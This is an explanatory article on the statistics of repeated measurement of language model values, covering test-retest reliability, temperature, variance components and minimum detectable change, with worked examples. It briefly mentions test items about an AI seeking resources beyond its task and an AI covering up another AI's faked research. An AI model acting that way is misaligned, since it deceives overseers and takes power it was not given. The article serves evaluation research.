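# Test-retest reliability and noise floors in measurements of language model values

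## How a model's values are measured, and why the reading varies

Researchers measure the values of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much as psychologists measure the values of people. They ask the model questions and turn its answers into a value score, such as an average rating on a questionnaire or the share of answers in which the model declines extra power. Test-retest reliability is how closely these scores agree when researchers repeat the measurement on an unchanged model. The noise floor is the spread of the differences between the repeated scores, and a study can claim to have found a change in values only if that change stands out from the noise floor.

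A standard questionnaire describes a person with the words "It is important to her to be rich" and asks respondents how much she is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A model may answer 2, then answer 3 when given the same text minutes later in a fresh conversation. Such differences are common. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models three questionnaire items twice, in identical prompts. Of the 139 pairs in which both answers were usable, 70.5% matched exactly.

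Suppose the provider then updates the model, and it answers 3. The update may have shifted its values a little towards money, or the old model might also have answered 3 on another try. One answer before the update and one after are not enough to tell which. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes the same problem for a whole test. He imagines a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training, and asks how much the results would have differed if the original model had been tested twice. Laboratories check a scale in the same way before relying on it, by weighing one object twice.

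### Three kinds of instrument

Rating-scale questionnaires come directly from psychology and survey research. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, consists of 40 short portraits of people, as *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) explains. Each portrait is an item, meaning one question or dilemma in a value test. One item for power describes a man who wants to be in charge, and one for security describes a man who wants his country to be safe. The score for a value is the average rating over its portraits. The World Values Survey, which social scientists have given to national samples since 1981, has similar items, such as one asking how important religion is in the respondent's life, with four answers from "very important" to "not at all important". Researchers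 paste such items into a prompt and ask the model for a number.

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six-point scale but replaces the portraits with replies to questions that people had sent to chatbots, forums and an advice column. The model rates how similar each reply is to its own thoughts. Because models are sensitive to the prompt, Han and colleagues average the ratings over six versions of the instructions, three of which list the answer options in reverse order.

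Dilemmas instead force the model to choose between two actions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses an example from the DailyDilemmas collection in which Emma must decide whether to make her state of health public. Disclosing it is linked to values including honesty and courage, while staying silent is linked to independence and privacy. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 3,000 similar dilemmas about AI systems. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking its medical research results, and must either report it or cover it up to protect trials that are helping dying patients.

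A single choice is weak evidence of a model's values, since a model could report the fraud for many reasons. Chiu and colleagues therefore treat each choice as a match in which the values behind the chosen action beat those behind the other. They use thousands of these matches to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, for 16 values, and then rank the values from 1 to 16. Ranks need some care in a study over time, because two values with nearly equal ratings can swap places when a few answers change.

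Free-text tests let the model reply in its own words. Often a second language model, called a judge, then classifies or grades the reply. Kaplan's test of self-interest has 30 questions about options that would give the model more resources or access than its task needs. Each question has six wording variants, which are meant to ask the same thing. The judge decides whether the model seeks the extra resource, declines it, or hedges. Only declining counts as aligned, so a model that shifts from declining to hedging loses as many points as one that shifts from declining to seeking. Kaplan also has the replies graded on a seven-point scale, which allows for degrees between the extremes.

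### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of picking the token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one.

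Temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first gives every token a raw score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature, T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and at zero, which by convention means greedy decoding, the model always picks that token. Suppose the model's probabilities at temperature 1 for the portrait of the rich woman are 60% for a 2, 30% for a 3 and 10% for a 1. Two runs, each using the prompt once in a fresh conversation, will then give the same answer only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and two runs match 65% of the time, while at zero the answer is always 2.

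Setting the temperature to zero reduces sampling variation, but it also discards information about how likely each answer is. The resulting score can therefore miss a large change in those probabilities or exaggerate a small one. If an update cut the probability of a 2 from 60% to 50% and raised that of a 3 from 30% to 40%, the answer at temperature zero would still be 2. If the probabilities had instead started at 46% and 44%, an update that shifted just two percentage points from the first answer to the second would have changed every 2 to a 3.

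The model, then, has a distribution over answers, and a single answer is one draw from it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition, and counted how often each configuration gave its most common rating. The median was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The paper calls this quite uniform, which is fair compared with the 14% to 20% expected by chance. But single answers can still differ often. If one rating comes up in 70% of runs, two runs agree at most 58% of the time.

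Researchers can measure one-digit answers without random sampling. Ye and colleagues note that some studies read the probabilities of the answer options directly, where the system exposes them. Free text is harder because a reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and each sampled token affects the choice of the next. A reply that happens to open with "It depends" will probably be categorized differently from one that opens with "No".

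### Where variation enters

The draw is one source of variation among several. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, also names the format of the prompt, disagreement among judges, the selection of items and changes in the provider's interface. Within a single round of measurement, variation can enter in five places:

1. The random draw of tokens. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked who was at fault, with five possible verdicts. When they repeated the test without changing a word, at temperature 0.4, the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the conflicts.
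2. The arithmetic of the serving system, meaning the provider's computers and software, where small rounding differences can change a token even at temperature zero.
3. The wording, which includes layout and the order of the options. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a case in which moral judgments moved when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".
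4. The judge, which may label the same reply differently on a second reading. Some replies are hard to label for anybody. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model sort free-form advice into their five verdicts, and asked two people to label a sample of 100 replies in which doubtful cases were over-represented. The two people agreed with each other on 66.1%.
5. The choice of items. Thirty questions about power are a sample of all the questions somebody might have asked, and another thirty would give a somewhat different score.

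Some of these sources affect a comparison between two dates more than others. Random sampling differs each time, so it adds noise to both readings. A researcher who keeps the wording and items fixed removes most of their effect from the difference between the two scores, but the finding then applies to those questions in that phrasing and may not hold for others. Kaplan similarly argues that if a judge has the same blind spots on both dates, they cancel in the comparison, unless the change in the model falls entirely within them. This requires using the same judge throughout the study.

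Different sources of variation also need different remedies. Running the test more times averages out random variation in the model's responses but doesn't reduce the effect of wording. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that adding more items doesn't help if the problem is disagreement among raters.

### Retesting a model and retesting a person

When a person retakes a questionnaire the next day, they remember the first test, which makes their two sets of answers more similar. After a year, the person may really have changed. Psychologists therefore have to choose an interval in between, and they can repeat the test only a few times.

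A model that researchers query through a provider's programming interface carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, unlike a chat product with a memory feature. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) put every item in its own conversation so that one answer cannot influence another. Models also don't tire, so a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times in an afternoon and get a close estimate of the whole distribution of answers. If the system stays the same for that afternoon, the spread is pure noise. Kaplan bases a check called the null test on this, comparing two independent samples from the same model. Because their true difference is zero, any difference that appears comes from the measurement itself.

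Over longer intervals, people become easier to retest than models, because a person who comes back after eight months is still the same person. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names, and Lin lists silent updates among the reasons a study may be impossible to repeat. Some models also disappear. When Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues returned to the 50 models of the earlier questionnaire study after eight months, 41 were still available. Researchers can avoid these problems by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and running it themselves, but many of the most widely used models are not open-weight.

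Ye and colleagues also point out a difference in principle between testing people and testing language models. Tests of people assume that the person is fairly stable, so a poor retest result counts against the questionnaire. With a language model, a low figure could result from a badly made questionnaire, an unstable model, or both, and the figure alone does not show which.

### Reliability and validity

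Published reliability figures for models range from mediocre to nearly perfect, largely because they compare different things. For the three items that Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues asked twice, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.55. When they averaged 35 other repeated items for each model, the correlation was 0.915, because random variations in opposite directions cancel out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of its scales, and contrasts this with people, whose memory and mood add noise.

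Correlations like these can mislead anyone tracking one model over time. They show whether models keep their positions relative to each other, which they usually do when their scores are far apart. Suppose many models' scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between two rounds will still exceed 0.95, even though two readings of the same unchanged model will differ by nearly 0.06 on average. For a study over time, the useful figure is the noise floor in score points, which can be used in a short formula to calculate the smallest detectable change.

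A score can also be reliable, meaning that it repeats, without being valid, meaning that it measures the model's values. The Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. That thermometer can still track a fever because its error is constant, but one stuck at 37 degrees cannot, even though its readings repeat perfectly. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. It scored their moral reasoning by stage of development on six dilemmas, and each model gave nearly the same kind of response to all of them, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) above 0.90. The average stage was 5.61 for a runaway trolley and 5.28 for stolen food. A score that hardly depends on the question will repeat very well, but it reflects a fixed manner of speaking more than any judgment about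 the dilemma.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the ten Schwartz values for each of eight open models, using both the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ. The two rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The researchers then ranked the values by how probable each model made a set of prewritten replies to real users' questions. People had already rated which values each reply expressed. This ranking correlated with the one from the 40-item questionnaire at only 0.31.

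The replies in this second measure are not the models' own, and Song and colleagues concede that it does not capture unconstrained behaviour. But they also checked the comparison on people, whose questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with. They attribute the difference to the questionnaire items, which make it obvious which value is at stake, so the models give the socially desirable answer. If that is right, a fall in a model's PVQ score for power after an update could be well above the noise floor and still be poor evidence about the replies that users get.

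## How repeat variation sets the smallest detectable change

Suppose a researcher has 40 yes-or-no items that ask whether a model would turn down power its task does not need. The value score is the share of "yes" answers, and the model answers "yes" to each item 80% of the time. The researcher measures the model in two waves, or complete rounds of measurement, one before an update and one after. The smallest difference between the two scores that would show a change depends on the number of items, the number of runs per item, and whether the update affects all the items alike.

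### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. He splits the score on item *i* into a long-run average and a random remainder:

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of "yes" answers the model would give over endlessly many runs, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of the runs that the researcher happened to make. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) has names for the two kinds of variation that result: data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise from the randomness of the answers. With *n* items and *K* runs of each, the standard error of the score, meaning its typical chance error, is

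$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}}$$

Var(*x*) is the variance across items of their long-run averages, and σ² is the variance of single answers to the same item, averaged over items. For a yes-or-no item with probability *p* of a "yes", the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 when *p* is 80%.

All 40 items in the example have the same long-run average, so Var(*x*) is zero. With one run per item, the standard error is √(0.16/40), or 6.3 percentage points. With ten runs per item, it falls to 2.0 percentage points.

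Real items differ more than this. Suppose the model answers "yes" every time on half of the items and 60% of the time on the other half. The average is still 80%, but Var(*x*) is now 0.04 and σ² is 0.12. One run per item again gives a standard error of 6.3 points, because the two variances still add up to 0.16. Ten runs give 3.6 points instead of 2.0, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of items. Miller considers a case where the long-run averages range evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, two runs per item cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

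He also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. If the questions in his example are true-or-false, a temperature of zero turns every long-run average into 0 or 1. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is then the same as for a single run at the ordinary temperature (1/12 + 1/6), and further runs can no longer reduce it.

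### The error in a difference

If each wave has its own items, the errors of the two scores are independent, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$. Researchers can usually do better by asking the same items both times and subtracting the first score from the second item by item. An item that always draws a "yes" then adds nothing to the error. For this paired comparison the formula becomes

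$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{nK}}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true change across items, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the run variances in the two waves. Var(*x*) has dropped out, because differences in level between the items cancel.

In the half-and-half example, with ten runs per item and no change in the model, using new items in each wave would give a standard error of 5.1 points, while reusing the same items would give 2.4 points for the same number of questions. The gain depends on how well item scores in one wave predict those in the other. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between different frontier models on popular tests. Scores from two versions of one model will probably correlate more strongly.

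In the main example, every item is at 80% and τ is zero. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16/40), or 8.9 points, with one run per item and 2.83 points with ten.

### Two thresholds with similar names

When nothing has changed, the measured difference still varies around zero, roughly in a bell curve whose width is the standard error of the difference. 5% of these chance differences lie more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. That distance is the significance threshold, which is 17.5 points in the example with one run per item.

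A change of that size is not one the study can count on finding. Suppose the true change is exactly 17.5 points. The measured difference will fall short of the threshold half the time, so half of all such studies would miss it. For a study to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true change must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The minimum detectable change is therefore

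$$\mathrm{MDC} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = 2.8 \times \mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}$$

or 25 points in the example. The 80% is a convention. Kaplan gives factors for converting to stricter ones: multiplying by 1.16 gives the change that a study would detect 90% of the time, and by 1.29 the change that it would detect 95% of the time. He suggests the stricter levels for a monitor whose worst error would be to pass an unsafe model.

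The table gives both thresholds for the 40 items, in percentage points. The last two columns are for an update whose effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Runs per item in each wave | Equal change: significance threshold | Equal change: minimum detectable change | Varying change: significance threshold | Varying change: minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
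| 1 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People often confuse the two thresholds because different fields use nearly the same name for both. In clinical research, *Polish Cultural Adaptation and Reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment of Motor Performance*, a study of a movement test for stroke patients, defines the "minimum detectable change" as 1.96 × √2 × SEM. The SEM, or standard error of measurement, is the chance error in one person's score, and multiplying it by √2 gives the error of a difference between two scores. This formula gives a significance threshold, and *The Modified painDETECT Questionnaire for Patients with Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis* uses it for a "smallest detectable change". The same usage appears in work on language models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reports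 a "minimum detectable difference" with the factor 1.96, while Miller's "Minimum Detectable Effect" and Kaplan's "minimum detectable drift" use the factor 2.8.

The minimum detectable change is 43% larger than the significance threshold for the same data. Researchers use the threshold to judge a difference after measuring it, and the minimum detectable change to decide beforehand whether a study is worth running. If a published "detectable" change of 17.5 points is a significance threshold, a researcher who mistakes it for a minimum detectable change and plans a study around it will have a 50% chance of missing a real change of that size.

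A study that detects no change can still put a limit on how large a change it might have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval of the difference. If the ten-run example showed a 2-point fall, the interval would run from about −6.7 to +2.7, and the study could rule out changes larger than 6.7 points in either direction.

All of these figures rely on the bell-curve approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it works for tests with thousands of questions but fails for small ones, and they advise against using it below a few hundred. For example, if a model says "yes" to all 40 items in a single run, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the next run might well contain a "no". So 25 points and 8 points are reasonable figures for planning, but a researcher running a 40-item test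 should check the threshold by measuring the same model twice.

### Items that change by different amounts

An update that makes a model favor money more may not affect its answers about computing power. If the true change varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gains the term τ²/*n*, which running each item more often cannot reduce. With ten runs per item, the minimum detectable change is then about 9 points instead of 8. Even with unlimited runs, it is 2.8 × 10/√40, or 4.4 points, and halving that requires 160 items.

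In Miller's larger example, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and the variation between questions prevents it from falling much further. These figures are slightly off because Miller uses τ² = 1/9, while the correlation of 0.5 he assumes between the two models' question scores implies 1/12. The corrected values are about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

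A null test cannot show how much the true change varies from question to question, because an unchanged model has a true change of zero on every question. Kaplan therefore divides the variability of each comparison into three parts. He measures the judge's part by scoring the same replies twice, measures the part due to the models' randomness with the null test, and attributes the rest to variation in the true change.

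Whether this remainder counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to know. The average change on the 40 items themselves is a definite quantity, and researchers can measure it as precisely as they like by adding runs. The limit of 4.4 points applies to claims about all the questions on power that could have been asked. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draw this distinction for tests of ability. They separate benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most claims about a model's values concern the wider population,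 since few readers care about 40 particular questions.

### Variance components, fixed and random

Items and runs are only two of the sources of variation. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for examinations with several tasks and examiners, extends the same arithmetic to any number of sources. A researcher first runs a pilot study that varies every source and estimates each one's variance component, the part of the total variation due to that source. The researcher then calculates the error of any planned design by dividing each component by the number of items, wordings or runs the design averages over.

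Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts the method to language models. For *n* items, each in the same *V* styles of wording with *K* runs, and leaving out judges and temperature, his formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{wording}}}{nV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nVK}$$

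The third component covers wordings that raise the score on some items and lower it on others. The second is not divided by *n*, so in a study with a single wording, adding items does not reduce it at all. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals get narrower but the error from wording and judges does not shrink.

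The pilot has to vary each source of variation it is meant to measure. Anand points out that researchers cannot calculate a noise floor from a single-run design, because they cannot separate random variation from real differences between particular combinations of model, item and judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about the wording of a judge's instructions, and adds that even three phrasings give an imprecise estimate of the variation due to wording. The largest source of variation differs a good deal between kinds of test.

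The theory also requires researchers to classify each source as random or fixed. A source is random if the examples in the study stand for a larger set about which the researcher wants to draw conclusions, and fixed if those examples are the only ones that matter. Messing treats items and wordings as random. He treats the judge model and the temperature as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalize to every judge. Averaging over more examples of a random source reduces the error from it. A fixed choice has to be reported as part of the result, preferably with a note on how the result changes with the choice. The classification also affects the size of the error bars. Messing's formula includes a component for judges, and he concedes that his intervals are too wide for anyone interested only in a fixed panel. They contain the true value 99% to 100% of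 the time, when the target was 95%.

### Wording and judges in a comparison over time

Reusing the same wordings in both waves cancels their effects from the comparison, except to the extent that the updated model reacts to them differently. For example, the update may have made it more sensitive to formal language. These changes in reaction behave like τ, but vary between wordings instead of items.

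If the researcher rewords the instructions for the second wave, each wave has its own wording error, and these errors do not cancel in the difference between waves. If scores vary across phrasings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the two errors add 2 × 0.05² to the variance of the difference. In the example with ten runs and varying change, this raises the minimum detectable change from 9 points to about 22. Using five new phrasings per wave, with two runs of each, would lower it to about 13 with the same number of answers.

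Rewording individual questions raises the minimum detectable change much less than rewording the shared instructions. If the researcher keeps the instructions and rewrites each of the 40 questions separately, some rewrites will push the score up and others down, so their effects partly cancel. With the same standard deviation of 5 points per item, the minimum detectable change rises only from 9.1 to 9.6.

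Keeping the same judge does not remove all of its error either. Anand distinguishes a judge's general severity, which cancels when two systems' scores are compared, from its bias toward a particular system, which remains. The variance from this bias is not divided by the number of items, so only adding judges can average it out. Anand studies comparisons between different systems, but the same effect might appear when an updated model writes in a new style.

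### Why variants of one item are not independent evidence

Six wording variants of 40 items yield 240 answers, but the standard error should not be calculated as if these were independent. A model that turns down extra money in one phrasing will probably turn it down in the next, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new question would.

In the half-and-half example, the model always says "yes" to 20 items and says "yes" 60% of the time to the other 20, whatever the phrasing. Two answers to variants of the same item then correlate at 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. Treating all 240 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the score. The correct figure is √(0.04/40 + 0.12/240), or 3.9 points, so the 240 answers give the same precision as about 107 independent ones.

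Miller found the same problem in real tests of ability. One of them, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, and the translations resemble wording variants. With Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.86 points when he treated every translation as a separate question and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

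In a study over time, variants of the same item tend to change together, and so do repeated runs. With 40 items, 100 runs per item and a true change that varies by 10 points between items, an analyst who treated the 4,000 pairs of answers as independent would claim a minimum detectable change of 2.5 points, when the correct figure is 5.1. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a single participant who reads 40 sentences in an experiment.

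To fix this, the researcher averages all the answers to an item within each wave, whatever their wording, takes one difference between waves per item, and divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of items. The spread of the 40 differences already includes both run-to-run noise and variation in the true change. Kaplan addresses the same problem by resampling whole questions, each with its six variants, 10,000 times.

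### The intraclass correlation

Many studies report none of these quantities and give an intraclass correlation instead. In a test-retest study of patients, it is the share of the total variance that is due to differences between patients:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

*The 22-item Positive Health questionnaire (PH22) is reliable and applicable* counts systematic differences between the first and second test as error too, so the coefficient falls if everybody scores higher the second time. This version is better for a study of models because the researcher needs to know about any shift that appears when nothing has changed.

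The intraclass correlation, like the correlations between rounds of testing, can be high merely because the patients or models differ widely. It is about 0.95 for the models in the earlier illustration, whose scores ran from 0.1 to 0.9 with a random error of 0.05. With the same test and the same error, it would drop to 0.5 for models whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05. In both cases, the significance threshold for a single model is 14 points and the minimum detectable change is 20 points.

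The coefficient also depends on how many runs go into each score. For the same Llama 3 answers to knowledge questions, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.780 for a single run and a reliability of 0.973 for an average of ten.

A reader who knows the standard deviation of the scores can get from the coefficient to the error. *Reliability and Responsiveness of Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Fatigued Persons* gives the usual conversion:

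$$\mathrm{SEM} = \mathrm{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{ICC}}$$

The coefficient gives no threshold without the standard deviation. Another reason Anand prefers thresholds in points is that a study has far fewer systems than answers, which makes the spread between systems hard to estimate. In his data, the uncertainty in that spread exceeded 100%, compared with about 7% for the threshold.

### The reliable change index

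Clinical psychologists have a standard way to decide whether one patient has improved. Jacobson and Truax proposed it in 1991. They divided the change in the patient's score by the standard error of the difference, and called the change reliable if the ratio exceeded 1.96:

$$\mathrm{RCI} = \frac{\text{score}_2 - \text{score}_1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_1^2 + \mathrm{SEM}_2^2}}$$

Cacioli applied this index to updates of language models, with individual test questions in place of patients. He took 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Four small open models each answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7: Llama 3 and its successor 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3. A model's score on a question was the share of its ten answers that were correct. He used the reliability of these scores to calculate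 one standard error of the difference for each pair of models, 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. Multiplying by 1.96 gave thresholds of 0.167 and 0.107.

Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. There was no reliable change on 79% of the questions for Llama and 72% for Qwen, but more than half of the questions could not show one because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Of the remaining questions, Cacioli classed 34% as improved and 28% as worse for Llama, and 47% as improved and 39% as worse for Qwen. He concludes that a small average gain can result from large gains and losses that mostly cancel out.

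A single threshold is a poor fit for questions whose scores vary by different amounts. Scores vary widely between sets of ten answers when a model gets a question right half the time, and not at all when it always gets the question right. Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 questions right every time or wrong every time, and these questions lower the shared standard error. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.167 flags any difference of two or more answers. For an unchanged question with a 50% chance of a correct answer, the binomial distribution gives a 50% probability of such a difference, ten times the intended rate. At a 90% chance of a correct answer, the false alarm rate is still 24%. Keeping the rate below 5% for the 50% question would require a threshold of five answers out of ten.

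Cacioli checked his counts against chance using 1,000 random permutations of the version labels. For Llama, 321 questions improved and 270 got worse, both above his upper limit for chance of 229. For Qwen, 306 improved, just above the limit of 299, and 254 got worse, which is below it.

This test seems to show only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the flagged questions changed. Swapping the labels "old" and "new" on a question turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size, so a question that crossed the threshold by luck still crosses it after the swap. The limits of 229 and 299 are almost exactly what coin flips would give for the direction of 426 and 560 flagged questions, the numbers of changed questions that Cacioli reports elsewhere in the paper.

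The Llama figures are also inconsistent, since 321 and 270 add up to 591, not 426. If 591 questions were flagged, the limit would be about 315, which the 321 improvements exceed but the 270 deteriorations do not. A suitable check would be to pool the 20 answers to each question and split them at random into two sets of ten, or to compare two sets of ten from the same model.

Cacioli describes the single threshold as conservative because separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions flagged even more changes. He is right about questions with scores close to 0% or 100%, which hardly vary, so a smaller difference would be convincing. In the middle of the range, the threshold is less than half of what it should be. The larger number of flags does not show that the single threshold is conservative unless it is known how many of them are false.

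Much of the change he found must still be real. Among the questions he classed as changed, the median shift for Qwen was nine answers out of ten, which chance would almost never produce. For Llama the median was five, and about 70% of the questions shifted by four or more. The smaller shifts are doubtful, and they make his comparison with ordinary testing at temperature zero less reliable. That testing showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions the index flagged. He counts these 42% as real changes that the testing missed, but some were probably false alarms by the index.

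His data also help to judge whether a variation of 10 points between items is realistic. A rough calculation from his averages suggests that the changes between the two Llama versions had a standard deviation of at least 20 points across all 2,000 questions, after subtracting the noise. The overall score moved by less than 2 points. An update may affect value questions differently from these knowledge questions. But if the changes on a value test varied as much between items, a 40-item test could not reliably detect an average change below about 9 points, even with unlimited runs.

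## Experiments that repeat the same question

The formula for the minimum detectable change uses the run variance, which is how much a model's answers to one item vary when nothing else changes. Researchers can measure it by giving the same model the same prompt repeatedly, but few studies of values do only that. Some published figures on model instability come from designs that also changed the order or selection of the questions, so they cannot be used as the run variance.

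### One five-point item at three temperatures

In the table's example, a model is almost equally likely to answer 3 or 4 on an item with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first row gives the model's probabilities at temperature 1, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs match |
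|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 40% | 42% | 8% | 3.46 | 0.83 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% | 4.4% | 3.50 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 0 | 100% |

The second row comes from raising each probability to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43, and rescaling the results so they add up to 100%. The answer 4 has a probability of 0.42, and 0.42 to the power 1.43 is 0.290. The five results add up to 0.618, so the rescaled probability of the answer 4 is 0.290/0.618, or 46.9%.

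Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 mostly removes the rare answers. It hardly changes the split between 3 and 4, with 4 going from 1.05 to 1.07 times as likely as 3. At temperature zero the model always answers 4, so a repeat test would show perfect agreement even though the underlying probabilities of 3 and 4 are nearly equal.

The near-tie still affects the score at temperature zero. The reported answer is 4.0, about half a point above the average at temperature 1. If just over one percentage point of probability moved from 4 to 3, every temperature-zero answer would become a 3, but the average at temperature 1 would fall by only about 0.01. Running the item 100 times at temperature 1 reveals the split and gives an average with a standard error of 0.08. At temperature zero, all 100 runs return a 4, so a researcher cannot distinguish this item from one on which the model gives a 4 with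 99% probability at temperature 1.

Researchers cannot always set a model's temperature to zero. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models in April 2026 and set the temperature to zero for those from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ran at their providers' default temperatures. Anthropic's interface did not allow a temperature of zero with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's default was above zero.

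### Steady totals from unsteady answers

The cleanest repeat experiment used knowledge questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked open models each four-option general-knowledge question in MMLU-Redux ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option at least nine times, whether or not that option was correct.

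| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

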